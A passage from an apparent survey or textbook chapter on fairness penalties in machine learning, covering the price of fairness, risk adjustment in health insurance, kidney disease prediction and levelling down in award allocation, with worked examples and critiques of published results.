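Suppose a model predicts prison sentences, and the man and woman in each of these pairs actually received the same sentence, so that d = 1:

| Actual sentence | Prediction for the man | Prediction for the woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 years | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| 12 years | 14 | 11 | 3 |

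For the 4-year and 8-year pairs alone, the individual penalty is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The group penalty is zero because the differences of 2 and −2 cancel before squaring. Adding the 12-year pair raises the individual penalty to 17/3, or about 5.7, and the group penalty to (3/3)² = 1.

If a model predicts a sentence two years longer for a man than for a comparable woman, an opposite error in somebody else's case does not help him. The individual penalty counts his case in full, while the group penalty measures only the overall difference between the groups.

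For yes-or-no outcomes, Berk and colleagues add a hybrid penalty. It is the sum of two group penalties, one calculated over pairs where both people had the positive outcome and the other over pairs where both had the negative one. Errors can cancel only between people with the same outcome, so the hybrid resembles a smooth version of equalised odds.

If every cross pair had a weight of 1, the individual penalty would equal

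(gap between the group averages)² + variance of predictions in group 1 + variance of predictions in group 2

and the group penalty would be the squared gap alone. The individual penalty therefore discourages any spread in the predictions, even between two people in the same group. The outcome weights soften this, since they mostly count spread among people with similar outcomes.

### Convexity and the model that predicts the same for everyone

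A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An optimiser that keeps moving downhill on such a function ends up at the lowest value, because there are no other low points where it could get stuck. The usual losses for linear and logistic regression are convex in the model's weights, and so are all of these penalties, so their sum is convex too. Because the objective is convex, unlike the prejudice remover's, a bad trade-off is more likely to come from the data or the kind of model than from the optimiser.

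The penalties are convex, but a useless model can still minimise them. If a model predicts six years for every defendant, every difference between its predictions is zero, and so is every penalty. Berk and colleagues found that as λ grew, the models on all six datasets converged to the best constant prediction.

They also point out that a perfect predictor would have only small penalties, so the penalties do not directly conflict with accuracy. With continuous outcomes, though, the penalties would not be zero. For a pair whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart, correct predictions differ by 1 and the weight is 0.37, so the pair adds 0.37 to the sum used to calculate the individual penalty. Even a perfect model would have to move its predictions slightly closer together to reduce that.

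### Calculating the price

The size of a fairness penalty depends on the dataset, so Berk and colleagues rescale it. They define the price of fairness as

PoF(α) = lowest mean squared error with a penalty of at most α times its unpenalised level ÷ mean squared error of the unpenalised model

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome. At α = 1 nothing has to change, so the price of fairness is 1. A price of 1.25 means error rises by 25%.

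A model that explains half the variance of an outcome rescaled to unit variance has a mean squared error of 0.5. One crude way to cut either fairness penalty to a quarter of its original level is to move every prediction halfway to the overall mean, which halves every difference between people's predictions and so quarters both penalties. The error rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (½)² = 0.625, so the price of fairness is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 by this method. A better model might reach the same penalty with less error, so 1.25 is an upper bound on the price.

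The same method halves the penalty at a price of fairness of 1.09 and removes it entirely at a price of 2. Removing the second half of the penalty causes nearly all of the loss, so a curve that starts almost flat and then steepens needs no special explanation.

The price of fairness is also limited, because a fair model never has to do worse than the best constant prediction. If the original model explains half the variance, fairness can at most double its error. If it explains a tenth, the error can rise by at most 11%. A low price may therefore mean only that the model had little accuracy to lose. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models do badly on some of their datasets, and cite earlier work that found this for the credit card data.

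### What the six datasets showed

| Dataset | Outcome | People or places | Features | Groups by | Size of smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 14 | Gender | 10,771 |
| Communities and Crime | Rate of violent crime | 1,994 | 128 | Race | 227 |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending | 3,373 | 19 | Race | 1,455 |
| Default | Default on a credit card | 30,000 | 24 | Gender | 11,888 |
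| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 36 | Gender | 12,079 |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 17 | Gender | 385 |

Berk and colleagues used linear regression to predict crime rates and sentences, and logistic regression for the rest. They varied λ on each dataset and measured error and disparity on people who were not in the training data.

On COMPAS and Default, reducing the individual penalty added almost no error until the penalty was quite small, after which error rose dramatically. On the other four datasets, error rose at a roughly constant rate as the penalty fell. A constant rate makes λ awkward to use because a small change in λ can remove most of the disparity, as it did for the clinic at λ = 300.

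On the rescaled measure, the price of fairness rose steadily for Communities and Crime and for Law School, and stayed fairly low for COMPAS and Sentencing. It also depended on the penalty. On Default, it rose steeply under the group and hybrid penalties but much less under the individual one.

The steady price of fairness on the Communities and Crime dataset is weak evidence about majority-Black communities, because the two groups may have been split by which race earns most, not by population share. Berk and colleagues say they grouped places by whether Black residents made up a larger percentage than any other race. But according to the dataset's documentation, the columns they list for this, such as blackPerCap and whitePerCap, hold income per head.

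Berk and colleagues also compared a single model that leaves out race or gender with separate models for each group. Separate models barely improved the trade-off on most datasets and sometimes made it worse. The rescaled measure showed two exceptions. With a single model, the price of fairness was much higher for Law School under the group penalty and much lower for Adult under the individual penalty. They conclude that whether a model may use race or gender could matter less than people expect, at least for linear and logistic models on data like these.

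### How overfitting reversed the expected order

On COMPAS and Default, reaching a low level of group disparity sometimes lost more accuracy than reaching the same level of individual disparity, and separate models sometimes did worse than a single model. Both results contradict the theory. For any given model, the group penalty is never larger than the individual penalty, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Reaching a given level of group disparity should therefore never lose more accuracy than reaching the same level of individual disparity. Separate models should never do worse than a single model, because each of them could be identical to it.

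The theory describes the training data, and Berk and colleagues attribute the reversals to overfitting. In a linear model, the group penalty depends on just one combination of the weights. With 128 features, a model can set that combination to zero on the training data and still use the others to fit chance patterns. New people have slightly different features, so the same weights no longer cancel out and the gap between groups returns. The individual penalty pulls all the predictions together, much as an ordinary penalty against overfitting does, so its effect holds up better on new data. Separate models have twice as many weights to fit, and each learns from only part of the data.

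Berk and colleagues added a term γ‖w‖ to control overfitting by keeping the weights small, and chose γ by testing on held-out data. The chosen γ was usually larger for the group penalty and for separate models, which made their predictions vary less and reduced their accuracy.

The way γ was chosen may also explain why the group penalty led to a constant prediction, even though the penalty's formula does not require one. The tests scored each γ by the error on held-out people plus λ times their disparity. When λ is very large, even a small disparity outweighs the error, so the safest choice is a γ that makes the model predict the same value for everyone.

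Sampling adds to the problem, because Berk and colleagues calculated the penalties from a random sample of cross pairs, with twice as many pairs as there were people in the smaller group. For Communities and Crime, that means 454 pairs out of about 401,000. They report that using more pairs did not substantially improve the results. Still, the weak results for separate models apply to samples of this size, and such models could do better on a larger dataset.

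### Comparing a person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for people with similar features. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two. This comparison can show whose prediction differs from those of similar people, whereas a penalty on pairs shows only which two predictions are inconsistent with each other.

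This lets some differences cancel out again. If a model predicts a salary of $50,000 for one employee, and $40,000 and $60,000 for two equally similar colleagues, the employee's prediction equals the colleagues' average even though each of theirs is $10,000 away. Zhao and Ng accept this in exchange for a less restrictive rule. Their penalty also doesn't take protected groups into account. If most women's nearest neighbours are other women, a model could underpredict every woman's salary without any one woman's prediction differing much from her neighbours'.

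Zhao and Ng tested both kinds of penalty on data including 10,000 employees' salaries and 1,338 people's medical insurance charges. Because λ is on a different scale for each penalty, they compared models that had reached the same level of consistency. Neither penalty was better in every case. The pairwise penalty sometimes left fewer people out of line with their neighbours, but it often increased error more, especially in regression.

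### Four public programmes with almost no loss

Berk and colleagues write that demanding fairness "will always come at a cost of reduced predictive accuracy". On the training data, it either reduces accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because restricting the choice of model cannot lower the smallest possible error. This reasoning does not determine how much accuracy a real programme loses on new people.

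Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied it in four settings, each with too few places for everyone who might need one:

- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
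- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out.
- DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms, had published data that the researchers used to imagine help for 1,000 projects at risk of missing their targets.

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who turned out to need help. They measured disparity by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, the share of those in need in each group whom the programme reaches. They gave each group its own cut-off instead of penalising the model, and kept the total number of places fixed. They chose the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

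Without adjustment, the true positive rate in the jail programme was 50% higher for White people than for others, and the disparity for students was as large as 250%. The separate cut-offs greatly reduced these disparities. Precision never changed by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84).

The one-point limit is more useful than the p-value, because a high p-value doesn't prove that the loss is zero. One point is five people out of 500 in the jail programme. For the students, it is 100 out of 10,000, which a ministry might not consider negligible.

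Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision is small because places are scarce. With few places, the cut-off is high, and many people just above and just below it need help. Suppose an agency moves 50 of its 500 places from a group where 55% of the people near the cut-off need help to one where 50% do. It would reach 2.5 fewer people in need, so precision would fall by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where places are plentiful or where the model predicts much worse for one group. But when they varied the number of places in the jail programme, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment.

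These results are compatible with the steep curves Berk and colleagues found. Precision depends only on who gets a place, so moving a model's cut-offs need not make any prediction worse. Mean squared error counts every prediction, including those for people far from a cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues' results are more useful to an agency with a fixed number of places, and Berk and colleagues' to an organisation that uses the predicted number itself.

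### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these measurements compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. A model that correctly identifies all 100 qualified people disagrees with 20 of the 200 records, so its measured accuracy is 90%. A model that copies the managers has a measured accuracy of 100%, but its true accuracy is 90%. Switching from the second model to the first achieves parity and raises true accuracy by ten percentage points, even though measured accuracy falls by ten.

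Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation, because nobody has unbiased records for a real dataset. In one experiment they treated the reoffending records in COMPAS as the truth, resampled the test data so that both racial groups reoffended at the same rate, and added a known amount of bias to the labels. They trained several models on the biased labels, some with a penalty on the squared gap in average predicted probability between the groups. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

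The result depends on the assumption that the groups truly have equal rates. Wick and colleagues admit that the argument seems almost circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find that fair models are closer to it. They reply that the finding was not guaranteed, because random guessing is also fair. They also dropped the assumption and used the COMPAS data without resampling. Parity lowered accuracy at first, and raised it only once they had added enough bias to the labels. The reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, accepted it for its ideas but found its experimental validation lacking.

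The simulations show that a measured trade-off can have the wrong sign, but not whether it does in Broward County. That depends on how far arrests there misstate crime, which is not in the data. The same doubt applies to the results of Rodolfa and colleagues, whose jail programme defines need by future bookings. If the police book one group more readily than another, that bias carries over into the true positive rates, even when the rates are equal.

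Bias can also enter through the features. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) recommends demographic parity when the features are biased and equalised odds when the outcomes are biased. Wick and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second recommendation, because equalised odds compares error rates measured against the biased outcomes.

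### Newer curves

More recent measurements mostly find a trade-off, but its size varies widely. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) trained a small neural network on four datasets with penalties based on eight definitions of fairness. Four of the definitions use ratios between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The other four pair similar people from different groups and average the ratios between their predicted probabilities. A ratio of 1 means parity. On Adult, the network started with an accuracy of 84.9% and ratios between 0.46 and 0.63. Accuracy held fairly steady at low penalty weights and fell more noticeably at higher ones, with larger drops for definitions that started further from parity. On MEPS, a survey of medical care, a small weight slightly improved accuracy. Results on 1,000 German credit records were erratic.

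The study's objective keeps rewarding a higher ratio even above 1, so a large enough weight could push a model past parity, as the signed gap did for the clinic. The network's accuracy on COMPAS was 96.6%, whereas Lin and Booth's models reached about 68% on data from the same source. One of the inputs probably revealed the outcome, so the COMPAS curve is best ignored.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (January 2026) reports that halving disparity on Adult lowers accuracy by just 2%, while on COMPAS even small reductions in disparity can require lowering accuracy by nearly 33%. Berk and colleagues had found COMPAS to be one of the datasets where fairness worsened predictions least. If the starting accuracy was near 68%, losing a third of it would leave about 45%. Always predicting the more common outcome would be more accurate and have no disparity, so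 a loss this large reflects the method more than the data.

Sharma and colleagues found a related problem in November 2026 when they compared existing methods with their estimate of the best possible frontier. Many methods had more error than the achievable minimum even when they weren't required to reduce disparity, possibly because of overfitting. A curve from one method can't show how much of the lost accuracy is necessary for parity and how much is due to the method itself.

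### What a penalised model estimates

Adding a penalty changes the meaning of even an ideal method's predictions. Minimising squared error leads a model to predict the average outcome for people with given features. Minimising absolute error leads it to predict the median, and minimising the number of wrong yes-or-no answers leads it to predict the more likely answer. Statisticians say that each loss "elicits" the quantity it leads the model to predict.

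Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, asked when adding a fairness penalty leaves unchanged the quantity that the loss elicits. For decisions with a finite number of options, and under mild conditions, this happens only when the penalty alone would elicit the same quantity or never affects the choice. Penalties on gaps in treatment rates or error rates fail this test. A penalty for predictions that stray from people's true probabilities passes, as does one that gives more weight to the errors of small groups. These two penalties don't change the best decision for anybody, but they can still help when a simple model can't fit every group well.

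Take two people from different groups, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of a positive outcome. Finocchiaro's objective is (1 − λ) times the average error plus λ times the absolute difference between the two decisions. Without the penalty, each person gets a yes if their own probability exceeds ½. With it, both get a yes when p₁ + p₂ is at least 1 and each probability is at least

(1 − 3λ) / (2(1 − λ))

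At λ = 0.2 this minimum is 0.25. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, both people get a yes. If the first person's probability falls to 0.6, the sum is only 0.9 and both get a no, even though the second person's probability is still 0.3. Once λ reaches ⅓, the two always get the same answer.

Finocchiaro compared this analysis with two datasets. In German lending data, 73% of older and 58% of younger applicants had the positive outcome. Because both rates exceed ½, the formula assigns the average member of each group a positive decision at any λ, and the penalties had little effect. In heart disease data, the rates were 75% and 45%. The formula predicts a change at a λ of about 0.05, but accuracy started to drop only above 0.3. Group averages are a rough guide because real groups differ in size and their members have many different probabilities.

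A similar calculation covers predictions on a continuous scale, which the theorem does not. Suppose two defendants from different groups have expected sentences of 10 and 6 years, and a model minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared difference between its two predictions. The best predictions keep the same total and divide the difference by 1 + 4λ. At λ = 0.25, they are 9 and 7. A prison service could still use their total to plan its cells, but a lawyer who relied on the first prediction would underestimate that defendant's expected sentence by a year.

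## Health plan payments and kidney disease: penalised regression in medicine

In health insurance, a plan may be paid the cost that a model predicts, so an error in predicting a group's costs can change the care its members are offered. By contrast, nobody was paid or treated on the basis of the predictions Berk and colleagues studied.

### How a formula makes people unprofitable

In many regulated insurance markets, insurers must accept everyone who applies and cannot charge sick people more. To keep insurers from losing money on sick enrollees, regulators use risk adjustment. A formula predicts each person's spending from their age, sex and past diagnoses, and the payment to the insurer depends on this prediction. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme for older Americans, works this way.

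These formulas predict individual spending poorly, but random errors matter little to a large insurer because they cancel out over thousands of people. Errors shared by a recognisable group don't cancel out. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, give the example of people with mental health or substance use disorders who cost $10,000 a year on average when the formula predicts $8,000, so the insurer loses an average of $2,000 on each of them. It can't turn them away, but it can make its plan unattractive to them. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* lists several ways to do this, such as leaving out the clinics they prefer, charging high copayments for their drugs, and using waiting times and prior authorisation. Everyone in the plan who needs that care is then worse off. According to *The goal of risk equalization in regulated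 competitive health insurance markets*, no country with such a market has yet seen insurers advertise that they have hired the best specialists for a chronic disease.

The relevant disparity is therefore the group's average shortfall in payment. Health economists use the opposite sign and call it net compensation, which is average predicted spending minus average actual spending. Equal predictions for both groups would be the wrong goal, because people with these disorders cost more.

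### Paying the right amount for mental illness

Zink and Rose used a random sample of 100,000 people from IBM MarketScan, a database of insurance claims from private health plans and large US employers. They predicted spending in 2016 from age, sex and 62 groups of diagnoses recorded in 2015. Average spending was $11,520 for people with mental health or substance use disorders and $5,880 for everyone else.

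Ordinary least squares, the standard method, pays the right average amount for every condition that has its own term in the formula, at least on the data used to fit it. But the standard diagnosis groups capture few of these disorders, and would have identified only 2.6% of the sample as having one, compared with 13.8% under a fuller classification. Adding a variable for the whole group would address this, but it can reward insurers for recording more diagnoses or providing unnecessary care.

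Zink and Rose instead changed how they fitted the existing variables. Write Y for a person's spending, Ŷ for the prediction, S for the average shortfall (Y − Ŷ) in the group and S′ for the average shortfall among everyone else. They compared two penalties:

- Net compensation penalty: minimise Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λS
- Mean residual difference penalty: minimise Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λ(S − S′)²

They also tested three constraints. The average constraint, taken from *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*, requires S = 0. The weighted average constraint leaves a chosen fraction of the original shortfall. The covariance constraint limits the covariance between group membership and the prediction error. These are the best results for each method, tested on people outside the training data:

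| Method | Variance in spending explained | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | −$1,872 | $293 |
| Mean residual difference penalty | 12.8% | −$1,208 | $188 |
| Weighted average constraint | 12.6% | −$411 | $62 |
| Net compensation penalty | 12.5% | −$232 | $34 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | $4 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | $4 |

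The paper's main result, a 98% improvement in fairness for a 4% loss of fit, comes from the last two rows of the table, which both use constraints rather than penalties. The better penalty removed 88% of the shortfall. The 4% is the relative fall in explained variance, from 12.9% to 12.4%. The loss looks smaller when measured by the price of fairness, because mean squared error rises by only about 0.6%.

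Zink and Rose also report the difference in net compensation between the groups, the ratio of predicted to actual spending, and the covariance. These measures add little, because total payments roughly match total spending, so any shortfall for one group is a surplus for the rest. The covariance, for example, is the difference between the groups multiplied by their two population shares. For ordinary least squares, this gives 2,165 × 0.138 × 0.862, or about 258, which is close to the 256 in the paper.

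### Weights on different scales

Zink and Rose compared the net compensation and mean residual difference penalties at similar values of λ, where the first looks much better, but the first penalises dollars and the second penalises dollars squared. With a linear formula and a squared penalty, the gap between the groups shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + kλ), where k depends on the data. The squared penalty reduced the gap from $2,165 to $1,396 at λ = 30,000, which gives a k of about 0.000018. At that k, λ would have to be around 390,000 for the squared penalty to match the net compensation penalty.

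The net compensation penalty can overshoot, like the signed gap in the clinic example. It worked best at λ = 10,000. At 20,000 and 30,000 the group was heavily overpaid, and at 30,000 explained variance fell to 9%. The software must have scaled this penalty differently from the printed formula. In that formula, raising the average prediction for the roughly 11,000 group members in each training set by δ dollars adds at least 11,000δ² to the squared error and, at λ = 10,000, reduces the penalty by only 10,000δ. The best increase would therefore be less than a dollar, but the reported increase was $1,640.

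A similar slip may explain why the covariance constraint gave the same result whether the limit was 20% or 80% of the original covariance. As printed, the constraint applies the limit to a sum over everyone in the data instead of an average, and at that scale all the limits are practically zero.

The small loss of fit also depends on the data. In one of Zink and Rose's simulations, with samples of 10,000, the average constraint reduced explained variance from 11.3% to −8.4%, which is worse than predicting the same spending for everyone. That formula left out a variable that helped determine who belonged to the group. When the remaining variables are worse at predicting membership, their coefficients have to change more to move money to the group, which distorts the predictions for everyone else more.

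### Who lost, and who gained too much

Closing the shortfall reduced the average overpayment for everyone else from $293 to $4, so as a group they were not underpaid. Zink and Rose didn't measure the effect on smaller groups within this group in the real data. In their simulations, helping one group generally neither helped nor harmed a second.

Evidence from the Netherlands is less reassuring. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* (Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar, 2020) used survey answers from about 380,000 people to reduce the underpayment for those who rated their health as fair or poor. Payments became more accurate for groups without their own variable in the formula and less accurate for groups that had one. Light constraints could do better than ordinary least squares on a measure that combines both kinds of error.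 This supports using a moderate penalty, which reduces the gap without requiring that it be closed.

The same thing probably happened within the group Zink and Rose studied. Their covariance constraint raised the payment for schizophrenia by 180%, the largest relative increase of any condition. But schizophrenia already had its own variable, so the average payment for it was about right under ordinary least squares. The new formula almost certainly overpays for people with schizophrenia to make up for people whose disorders it doesn't recognise. The group's average shortfall is then close to zero, but an insurer that can tell the two kinds of patient apart still loses money on those with unrecognised disorders.

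### What insurers do when the formula changes

Insurers do seem to exploit such differences. In 2004, Medicare began adjusting its payments to private plans for enrollees' diagnoses. Brown, Duggan and colleagues found in *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* that insurers then selected enrollees less on characteristics in the formula and more on those outside it. The government's overpayment to private plans rose after the reform, to an estimated $30 billion in 2006.

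Two recent studies examined a later change, when Medicare put dementia back into the Medicare Advantage formula after leaving it out for several years. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Adjustment for Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare Advantage*, compared enrollees with dementia to enrollees with stroke, paralysis or Parkinson's disease, which the formula already covered. After 2020, the share of people with dementia who had trouble getting care fell by 6.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the share with medical financial burdens fell by 9.2 points. The first drop is large, since only 8.7% of people with dementia reported such trouble over the whole period, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 11 points). People with dementia in traditional Medicare, where the formula doesn't apply, showed no such change. Satisfaction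 with the quality of care and access to specialists did not change significantly.

Insurers also recorded more dementia. Haye, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment and Dementia Diagnosis in Older Adults*, found that new diagnoses rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare. The rise was concentrated among people likely to have undiagnosed dementia, such as those over 85 and Black and Hispanic beneficiaries, which suggests that much of it was better detection. Some may have been upcoding, where insurers exaggerate illness to raise their payments. In 2024, Medicare began phasing in a formula meant to be less vulnerable to upcoding. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, calculated that the new formula lowers average risk scores by 5.8%.

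A constraint or penalty does not directly reward recording that someone belongs to the group, but it can still encourage upcoding. If the payment for schizophrenia nearly triples, so does the reward for diagnosing it. It also cannot easily help people who have only just become ill, because the formula relies on the previous year's diagnoses. Oskam, van Kleef and van Vliet (2025), in *Does Health-Based Prospective Risk Adjustment Adequately Compensate for Individuals*, found that Dutch insurers were substantially underpaid for people in the year of a new chronic diagnosis. These people were also more likely to switch insurer, which gives insurers a reason to make their plans unattractive to them.

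### Several groups at risk of kidney failure

Zink and Rose used a single weight for a single group, whereas Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, gave each of several groups its own weight. Their model predicts which patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to end-stage renal disease, when they need dialysis or a transplant. Treatment can delay this progression. In the US, Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian patients all reach end-stage disease more often than white patients.

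The data came from American primary care practices and covered 67,901 patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, of whom 2,817 progressed to end-stage disease in 2019. The predictors included age, sex, blood pressure, blood tests and other diagnoses from the previous two years. Nakamoto and colleagues used race and ethnicity only to calculate the penalties, not as predictors. They compared 8,178 Black, 1,434 Asian and 2,695 Hispanic non-white patients with 53,793 white patients. There were too few Native American and Pacific Islander patients to include.

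They penalised the gap in true positive rates, one half of equalised odds, because missing a patient who needs treatment does more harm than treating one who doesn't. The loss is

L = −Σ[Y ln P̂ + (1 − Y) ln(1 − P̂)] + Σ_g λ_g n_g (T_white − T_g)

where Y is 1 for patients who progress, P̂ is the predicted probability, n_g is the size of group g, and T is the average P̂ among patients in a group who progress. T is a smooth stand-in for the true positive rate. This gap also keeps its sign, so it can overshoot too.

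### Turning the penalty into weights on patients

Standard software can't minimise this loss directly, but most of it lets users give records different weights. Nakamoto and colleagues, adapting the method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, replaced the first term with the expected number of errors. Each patient then adds one amount to the loss if the model flags them and another if it doesn't, and the difference between the two is the weight on their record.

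Patients who don't progress have a weight of 1, because the penalty ignores them. If m_g is the number who progress in group g, the weights for patients who do are:

- In one of the three groups: 1 + λ_g n_g / m_g
- White: 1 − Σ_g λ_g n_g / m_white

When every λ_g is 0.05, a Black patient who progresses has a weight of 1 + 0.05 × 8,178/539, or about 1.76, while a white patient who progresses has a weight of about 0.67. Patients in two groups get both additions, so one who is both Black and Hispanic non-white has a weight of about 2.5. Once a shared λ passes about 0.15, the weight for white patients who progress becomes negative. The method then relabels each of them as a patient who didn't progress, and the software trains on these false labels.

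A logistic regression trained on weighted records no longer estimates a patient's true risk. Suppose only Black patients had a particular medical record, and 10% of them progressed. With a weight of 1.76, the model would estimate their risk at about 16%, above the 15% cut-off that Nakamoto and colleagues used for flagging patients. If only white patients had the record and 10% of them progressed, the estimate would be about 7%. In practice, patients in both groups have similar records, so each patient's score depends on how common those records are in each group, as in Menon and Williamson's rule for courts that may not use race. A doctor can use the flag but should not read the score as a probability.

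### Choosing three weights

With three groups, a developer has to choose three weights, and changing one affects the others' gaps. Nakamoto and colleagues drew many random sets of weights, trained a model with each, and used five-fold cross-validation to find the set with the best score:

Score = −[α × U/U₀ + (1 − α) × (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − 0.5)]

A is accuracy and U is the combined gap, with gaps in favour of the three groups counted as zero. A₀ and U₀ are the values for the unpenalised model. The user sets α, which serves indirectly as λ. If A₀ is 0.95, removing the whole gap is worth a loss of 5 percentage points of accuracy when α is 0.1, and 45 points when α is 0.5.

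This score has a serious weakness because it would rank a model that flags nobody above the unpenalised model at every α. Only about 4% of the patients progress, so flagging nobody is about 96% accurate and leaves no gap, which is better on both terms. The search avoids such a model, presumably because none of the weights it tries produces one. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for welfare here, since the 15% cut-off implies that missing a patient is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85/0.15).

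The user also has to decide how to combine the gaps. Nakamoto and colleagues tried weighting them by group size, weighting them equally, and using only the largest. In a simulation with one small group and two larger ones, using only the largest gap reduced the worst gap by 7 percentage points more than weighting by size did, but accuracy was 4 points lower. When all the groups were small, results varied much more from one simulation to the next.

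### What the penalty achieved

The table shows the main results for kidney disease. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Gap for Black / Asian / Hispanic non-white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.08 |
| Penalty, gaps weighted by group size | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0 / 0.10 / 0 |
| Penalty, gaps weighted equally, α up to 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.02 |
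| Constrained model, loose limit | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Constrained model, grid search | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0 / 0.17 / 0 |

Nakamoto and colleagues highlight the second row, where the average gap fell by 85% with no loss of accuracy. In the text they attribute this to weighting the groups equally, but in the table they attribute it to weighting by size, which fits the figures. If the groups count equally, the average gap fell by only about two thirds, because most of the gap for Asian patients remained.

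Judging by the reported gaps and group sizes, the rule in the third row flags about four more of the 104 Asian patients who progressed, but correctly flags about 170 fewer patients overall. Most of the reduction in the gap comes from missing more patients in other groups. Each fold of the cross-validation also contains only about 21 Asian patients who progressed, so flagging one more raises their true positive rate by almost five percentage points. A search over weights can easily select a weight because of such a jump rather than a real improvement.

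The size of the original gaps is also in doubt. Another table in the paper gives the unpenalised model a sensitivity of 0.38 for both Black and white patients and 0.40 for Hispanic non-white patients. If those figures are right, only Asian patients had a gap to close, and the highlighted model closed just part of it.

The constrained model with no gaps misses 86% of the patients who progress. The comparison with the penalised models isn't quite even, because the constrained methods optimise overall accuracy, and the most accurate rule for a rare disease flags hardly anyone.

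### Fair scores and better care

A smaller shortfall directly raises what an insurer earns from a patient, and the dementia studies suggest that care can improve as a result. But a flag for kidney disease has no effect until a clinic acts on it. Nakamoto and colleagues didn't study what doctors would do with the flags, and even their best model missed about 61% of the patients whose disease progressed.

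Both measures of disparity also depend on records affected by unequal care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare and found that a formula like the one for Medicare Advantage predicts $691 more than actual spending for Black beneficiaries and $1,088 more for Hispanic ones. A penalty that eliminated these differences would cut payments for both groups. But their spending is probably low because they have trouble getting care, so Reitsma and colleagues argue that payments may need to rise. They estimated what each group would spend with the same access to care as white beneficiaries, and raised payments by $518 for Black and $513 for Hispanic beneficiaries to match. This lowered explained variance by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 12.7%. They didn't study whether insurers would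 spend the extra money on these patients.

The kidney data have a similar weakness, because a patient counts as having progressed only if a later test or diagnosis code shows it. More than half of the patients had no recorded eGFR, the standard estimate of kidney function from a blood test, in the two years used for prediction. If a practice never tests or diagnoses someone whose kidneys are failing, that person counts as not having progressed, and flagging them does not change a model's true positive rate.

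## Student awards: choosing the fairest rule that no other rule dominates

One of the penalised kidney disease models narrowed the gaps between groups mostly by missing more patients in the groups it had served better. A penalty on the gap rewards this as much as finding more patients in the worst-served group, and a planner could even close a gap by helping nobody.

Viviano and Bradic make this objection with an example. A programme raises outcomes by an average of τ_A among the people it treats in group A and τ_B among those it treats in group B. It treats a share β_A of group A and β_B of group B. If disparity means the gap in group welfare, |τ_A β_A − τ_B β_B|, treating nobody reduces it to zero.

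A penalised objective also counts total welfare, which usually gives the planner a reason to treat people anyway. But this depends on λ. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population and W_A and W_B their average welfare. As long as group A is better off, the objective is

p_A W_A + p_B W_B − λ(W_A − W_B) = (p_A − λ)W_A + (p_B + λ)W_B

A small λ just moves weight from A to B. Once λ exceeds p_A, the weight on A's welfare is negative, so a loss for A raises the objective even if nobody in B gains.

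Suppose an award raises a student's chance of working in a startup by 40 percentage points in group A and 20 points in group B, and each group has 50 students. With 30 awards, the planner can give 10 to A and 20 to B, which raises the average chance by 8 points in both groups and uses every award. With 80 awards, the planner can't reach parity without withholding some. If all 50 students in B get one, their average gain is 20 points, and the remaining 30 awards raise A's average by 24. A planner with λ above 0.5 would withhold five awards from A to bring its gain down to 20. If the award worked only for students in A, the same planner would hand out none.

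### Levelling down

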